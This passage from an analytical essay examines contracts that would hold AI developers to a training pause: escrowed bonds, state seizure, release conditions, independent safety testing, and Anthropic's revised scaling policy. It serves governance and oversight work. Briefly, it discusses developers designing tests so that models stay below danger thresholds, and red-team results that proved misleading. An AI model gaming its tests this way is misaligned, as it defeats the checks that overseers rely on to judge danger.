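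An indemnity is more dangerous when it involves a third party that would also gain if training resumed. Suppose a chip supplier expected $12 billion in extra profit from resumed training. The developer, the government and the supplier would together gain $21 billion, which is more than the $20 billion bond. A bond large enough to deter the developer and the government may therefore be too small to deter them and their business partners together.

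The contract could require the developer to forfeit both the bond and any reimbursement for it. If a government then paid the developer $12 billion, the developer would be no better off. But the trustee would have to detect any reimbursement disguised as ordinary business.

### Seizure by the state

A government could also take the escrowed money back or cancel the claim to it. In 1933 Congress cancelled clauses in existing private contracts that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this two years later. To carry out the 1981 agreement with Iran, the President nullified orders that American creditors had obtained against Iranian assets and suspended their lawsuits, which the Court upheld in Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981).

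The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. This might protect a charity after a breach, when it would already be owed $20 billion. If the government acted before a breach, it could argue that the charity's claim was worth very little because the breach might never happen.

Keeping the bond abroad would make it harder for the developer's own government to reach, but would give another state power over it. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, even though central banks had long regarded such deposits as safe. A host country might also return a bond under diplomatic pressure.

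### After the developer has paid

Once the developer has forfeited the whole bond, the bond no longer deters it from training further. Dividing the forfeit into instalments would keep some money at stake, but small instalments may not deter the developer from resuming training in the first place.

Suppose none of the money comes back to the pair, and the developer needs three months to finish its model and collect the $9 billion joint gain. If it forfeits $2 billion at the start of each month, it will pay $6 billion and finish the model. Two instalments of $10 billion would work better, with the second due if the developer was still training a month later. Each would exceed the joint gain, so the developer would have reason not to resume training and, if it did resume, reason to stop. If it resumed by mistake and stopped within the month, it would lose only half the bond.

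More instalments of that size would require a larger bond. The parties could instead require the developer to refill the account after each forfeiture, but they would need a way to enforce this. The 1981 agreement set up a separate account to pay American claims against Iran and required Iran to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran stopped doing so in the early 1990s.

### Escrow for states

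Patell and Guest (2026) examine escrow between states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about restraint in using AI, not pauses by developers, but several of the difficulties they describe would also arise in a long pause.

A deposit loses its effect once the state gets it back. If the United States could recover its assets on a fixed date, it could behave well until then and attack afterwards. If the assets were instead returned some time after it reached a certain level of AI, its adversaries would at least have time to catch up or negotiate. Similarly, a developer could wait to get its bond back and then resume development, so the bond should stay in place until the danger has passed, even if that takes longer than expected.

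The deposit must also be large enough to outweigh what an aggressive state would gain. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country made much richer by powerful AI. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The same problem could arise much sooner in a pause contract. If the joint gain doubled every year from $9 billion, it would exceed a $20 billion bond in about 14 months. A bond of the developer's shares would tend to grow with the company, but a charity due to receive those shares would profit from the developer's success.

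A powerful state might also use force to recover its deposit. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest suggest that the party holding the assets destroy them as soon as it notices an attack. The state would then have to strike its adversary and the escrow at the same time, which is harder than striking the adversary alone.

Computing chips may be a promising deposit. The United States could house many chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit could stay in place indefinitely because the United States would still benefit from the chips.

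A paused developer could do the same, using the chips to serve its existing customers. But chips lose value as they become outdated. If they lost a third of their value each year, $20 billion of chips would be worth about $8.9 billion after two years. That is slightly less than the joint gain in the June case, so the developer would have to keep adding chips. The host might also want to seize the chips for its own use, or prefer the income from a busy data centre to enforcing the pause.

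Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent for automatic punishment. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one that wanted the sanctions back did not need the others' agreement. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected them as invalid.

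A pause contract could reverse the usual default in the same way. The developer would forfeit the bond 30 days after the laboratory reported a breach, unless several independent bodies all voted to stop the payment. A government could then no longer release the developer simply by delaying. Patell and Guest note that a powerful state might use any such override to escape punishment, but that without one, a false alarm could lead to disaster.

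## Conditions for lifting a pause written in advance

The harder a pause is to lift, the more harm it does if it was a mistake. The danger might not be real, or a less careful rival might take the lead while the developer waits. A release condition could end the pause in such a case, but someone has to decide whether it has been met, and race pressure may affect that person as much as it affects the holder.

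### The case for flexibility

Suppose resuming in the June case would do its $50 billion of harm only if the danger is real, while the developer and the government would gain their $9 billion either way. Resuming is then worthwhile overall if the danger has less than an 18% chance of being real. If new research cut that chance to 1%, a pause that nobody could lift would waste $8.5 billion on average.

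Rigid terms can also discourage developers from signing. Choi and Triantis (2026) argue in *Designing Contract Modification* that parties to long-term commercial contracts often change the terms because one of them has gained bargaining power. A party that expects its position to improve may delay signing, but it may sign earlier if it knows it can renegotiate.

Daniel Barnhizer, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, recalls that his uncle waited to lease his farm during an oil boom. The uncle got much better terms than a neighbour who had signed early, but missed almost two years of royalties. A developer that expects to take the lead in AI might also hold out for better terms, and could train a dangerous model before it signed anything. Clear release conditions could therefore protect the public if they persuaded developers to sign sooner.

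Choi and Triantis explain why long-term contracts often combine low damages with a duty to modify in good faith. Low damages make a threat to breach believable, which gets the other side to renegotiate. The duty limits how far a party can exploit the other's dependence on the contract.

Low damages would be dangerous in a pause contract. With the original $2 billion bond, the developer could gain $6 billion by training anyway and forfeiting the bond, while the public would suffer most of the harm. A duty of good faith would be safer, but it normally covers only how the parties treat each other. A government and a developer can be honest with each other and still ignore harm to outsiders, so the contract would have to require them to consider it.

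### Three reasons to end a pause

A pause might end because new evidence shows that the work is safe, because a rival has advanced, or simply because both parties would gain from ending it. Parties that only want the gain will probably claim one of the other reasons, so the contract has to specify what evidence would prove that the work is safe or that a rival has advanced.

Evidence of safety is hard to judge when a model that failed in June passes a stricter test in September. Suppose that before the September test, experts put the chance that the model was still dangerous at 90%. If a dangerous model passes the test 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, a pass reduces that chance to 50%, still far above the 18% threshold for resuming. A pass on a second, independent test with the same error rates reduces it to 10%, which is low enough to resume. The second pass adds little evidence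 if both tests have the same weakness.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a good test result that proved misleading. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the system to public testing, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

A rival's advance is harder to assess as a reason for lifting a pause, because the evidence may be secret or wrong. Suppose the government announces in August that a rival state has secretly resumed training. Lifting the pause would leave the world $20 billion better off if the claim is true, because the rival is less careful, but $41 billion worse off if it is false. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, lifting the pause immediately would lose $10.5 billion on average.

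If inspectors could settle the question within a month, and the delay would cost $2 billion if the claim was true, waiting would gain $9 billion on average. On these invented figures, the government should wait unless it is more than about 95% sure. A shorter lead would make waiting more expensive.

The developer may also have more time than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of the United States and China.

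Proof that a rival has advanced doesn't always justify resuming. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating resumes only if the strategic position it recovers is worth the extra cost and danger of a race. When a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leading country prefers to stay paused until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. A clause about rivals should therefore make resumption depend on whether it would help, as well as on whether the rival has advanced.

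In the same model, some forms of restraint by one country can raise the total risk. If the follower keeps racing, a 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. But a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the chance to 97%, and a rule that makes the leader's researchers use older AI models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when AI models are most powerful, which lets the less careful follower catch up.

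These results also assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes. If so, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance with the same pause is 79%. A holder that wants to lift a pause because the pause raises total risk should have to publish an independent forecast for each course, along with assumptions like this one.

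The parties' gain alone is a poor reason to resume, since it ignores harm to others. The decision is harder when a developer is running out of money. If it failed, its safety researchers might leave and a less careful company might buy its chips, so a rescue would also benefit the public. But the holder could lend the developer money or let it keep selling models that had passed the tests. Neither would require the dangerous training to resume, so financial distress doesn't need to be a release condition.

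### Six ways to write the condition

The table compares six forms of release condition. A contract could combine several of them. The effects of race pressure on each one are inferred, since nobody has tried them in a pause contract.

| Condition | Who decides | What they must observe | How race pressure could bend it | If the parties can replace the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Nobody, unless someone can extend it | The calendar | Those who could extend the pause refuse | They can simply bring the date forward |
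| Certified safety test | An independent laboratory | The model's behaviour | A borderline result becomes a pass | They choose a more lenient laboratory |
| Rivals' verified conduct | Inspectors | Rivals' chips and training runs | A suspicion becomes a finding | They choose someone who accepts the government's word |
| Waiting period with public notice | The holder, after the wait | The stated reasons and the public's objections | The holder claims an emergency | They shorten the wait |
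| Supermajority | A panel | The evidence the contract specifies | Most members share the same fear | They appoint supporters |
| Court approval | A judge | Whether circumstances have changed enough | The judge defers on national security | They send the question to an arbitrator |

### Expiry dates and growing computing power

Finke examined eight international agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies what would have to happen for the whole agreement to end. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. Finke therefore had little precedent for deciding when to relax a limit on AI.

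Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a pause by how accurately they track the danger, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have worked before. An expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the danger may outlast it. Developers that expect no extension can also spend the last months preparing to train again, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure.

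Finke recommends a five-year agreement among the NATO states and China to cap the computing power used in training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would need the states' approval. If the states couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A state that wants the cap to end therefore has a reason to reject every condition. A pause contract would be safer if the pause continued until an independent body approved its end. A distant final date could still protect the developer if that body stopped working.

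Growing computing power makes a long fixed term risky. In Gan's model, two countries pause together but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's paused model. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader's visible lead stays the same throughout, but the later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to respond.

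Whether the pause lasts then depends on the cost of inspections. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, before the cost of inspections, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other catches it in time. Complying therefore has a higher expected payoff than cheating once the chance of being caught in time exceeds about 32%.

Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspections. At the assumed price, spending 1.5 buys inspections that take 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of catching a cheat. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

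| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | At least 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

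Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. If only finishing first mattered, this follower's cheating wouldn't be decisive, because the leader would still finish first after waiting out a full 36-month pause. But pause contracts can use the general point that the review date should depend on how fast rivals are adding chips as well as on the calendar.

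A notice period uses up some of the same time. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months. If the leader in Gan's example had to wait four months after detecting cheating, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 10.9 months. The catch-up time would fall below that in about the fourth month of the pause. This calculation combines two papers, but it suggests that a notice period that seems short at signing could soon be too long for an emergency.

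### Certified safety tests

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal describes what should happen before work resumes. The developer would isolate the failed model, find out why it failed, make it safer, and add controls such as releasing it in stages. A third party would probably oversee this work. To resume, the model would have to pass stricter tests than those it failed, and the new tests might also be more varied.

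They warn that developers who run their own tests can design them so that their models stay below the danger threshold. An independent auditor reduces this problem, but in 2023 they thought only one organisation, ARC Evals, could test models for every developer. A shortage of auditors makes it harder for the parties to find a lenient replacement, but it also leaves few people able to check the auditor's work.

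Recent experience suggests that testers will need to use a lot of judgement. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. The assessment was more subjective than the company would have liked. A testing laboratory that heard a rival was catching up with the developer might resolve such doubts in the developer's favour, even if it never falsified a result.

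The contract could reduce this risk by having a second laboratory repeat the tests without knowing the first result, and by paying both laboratories the same fee whatever they find. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports offer a partial model. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. But the reviewers only comment on the reports, and their approval isn't a condition for training.

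A pause contract could give an outsider a similar say in hiring and dismissing the laboratory, so the developer and the government couldn't replace it by themselves.

### Clauses about rivals and Anthropic's change of policy

A clause tied to rivals' conduct requires someone to observe the rivals. Inspectors might count chips and audit data centres, as in the American-Chinese pause that Gan examines. But a contract between a government and a domestic developer can't give inspectors access to another country. Without a treaty, the decision to lift the pause would probably rest on intelligence reports, and the agencies writing them might answer to the government that wants it lifted.

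Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) shows how such a clause can work when the company itself decides whether it applies. It describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The earlier policy already had an exception, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The reasoning was that this would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

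Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general commitment with narrower ones. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
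- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Under the policy, Anthropic promises to wait only if it has clear evidence of a lead. It has not promised to wait if a careless competitor is close behind, or if it can't tell how close its competitors are. A pause contract could instead keep the pause in place unless someone proved that a rival had advanced.

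Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. It would prefer that third parties judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

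According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also thought the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause. In a pause contract, an outside laboratory would partly solve this problem, provided the developer couldn't influence its decision.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the old version required Anthropic to pause unilaterally. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but points out that the company could always revise the policy.

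Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Oliver Habryka reports in thezvi's article that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but still wants to hold the company accountable. Thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but expects it to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

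Thezvi also reads the new text as letting Anthropic be the first to cross a danger threshold, even when the extra risk is large. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead limits this, but only if Anthropic believes its lead is significant. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replies that the company had misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026. He thinks the new commitments still have some force because they require more transparency that outsiders can verify.

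Later versions stated more clearly that the company was free to pause, but did not require it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 keeps the clause about a lead and adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The rewrite needed no agreement from a holder, so it is weak evidence of how a government would behave. But it shows that a safety-minded company can come to see a fixed commitment as harmful once it expects to be racing.

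### Notice, votes and judges

A waiting period gives the public and rivals time to respond before training resumes. Anthropic's policy doesn't require one, since the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Among the treaties Finke surveys, the notice required for withdrawal was three months for New START, six months for START, and one year for the Paris Agreement.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reversed its decision before the notice period ended. It withdrew in 2003. A waiting period can give a party time to change its mind, but it can't stop one that is determined to leave.

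Several treaties also require a state to name the "extraordinary events" that made it withdraw. The state judges for itself whether events qualify, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke rates such clauses poorly for accuracy and ease of verification. In a pause contract, the holder could describe any rival's progress as extraordinary, so someone other than the holder should check the claim during the waiting period.

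The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter, because a state at war remains bound until the conflict ends. A pause contract could rule out lifting the pause during a crisis, when pressure to race would be greatest. But no state with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty, which suggests the parties who most need such a clause may be the least willing to accept it.

A supermajority requirement works well if voters judge the evidence separately. Suppose a release needs seven votes from a panel of nine, and each member has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. The release then passes about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 10% under a simple majority. But if fear of a rival raises each member's chance of error to 70%, the release passes about 46% of the time, even with the seven-vote requirement.

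The parties could also weaken the panel by choosing its members. If they replaced four of the nine with people certain to vote for release, the release would pass about 16% of the time even when the other five were calm. Independent bodies with different interests, such as a university, an insurer and a safety institute, should therefore appoint the members for fixed terms.

A judge is more independent than a panel the parties choose. In Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a party seeking to change a consent decree must show a significant change in circumstances. Ordinarily, an event the party expected when it agreed to the decree isn't enough. A decree, like a trust document, could therefore record that both parties expected rivals to advance.

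In Rufo, however, the inmates opposed the change. If a developer and a government both wanted the pause lifted, no opponent would test their evidence, so the decree should appoint an outside lawyer to defend the pause. The pause should also be part of the court's order, because the parties could amend a private clause themselves, even one that required a judge's approval.
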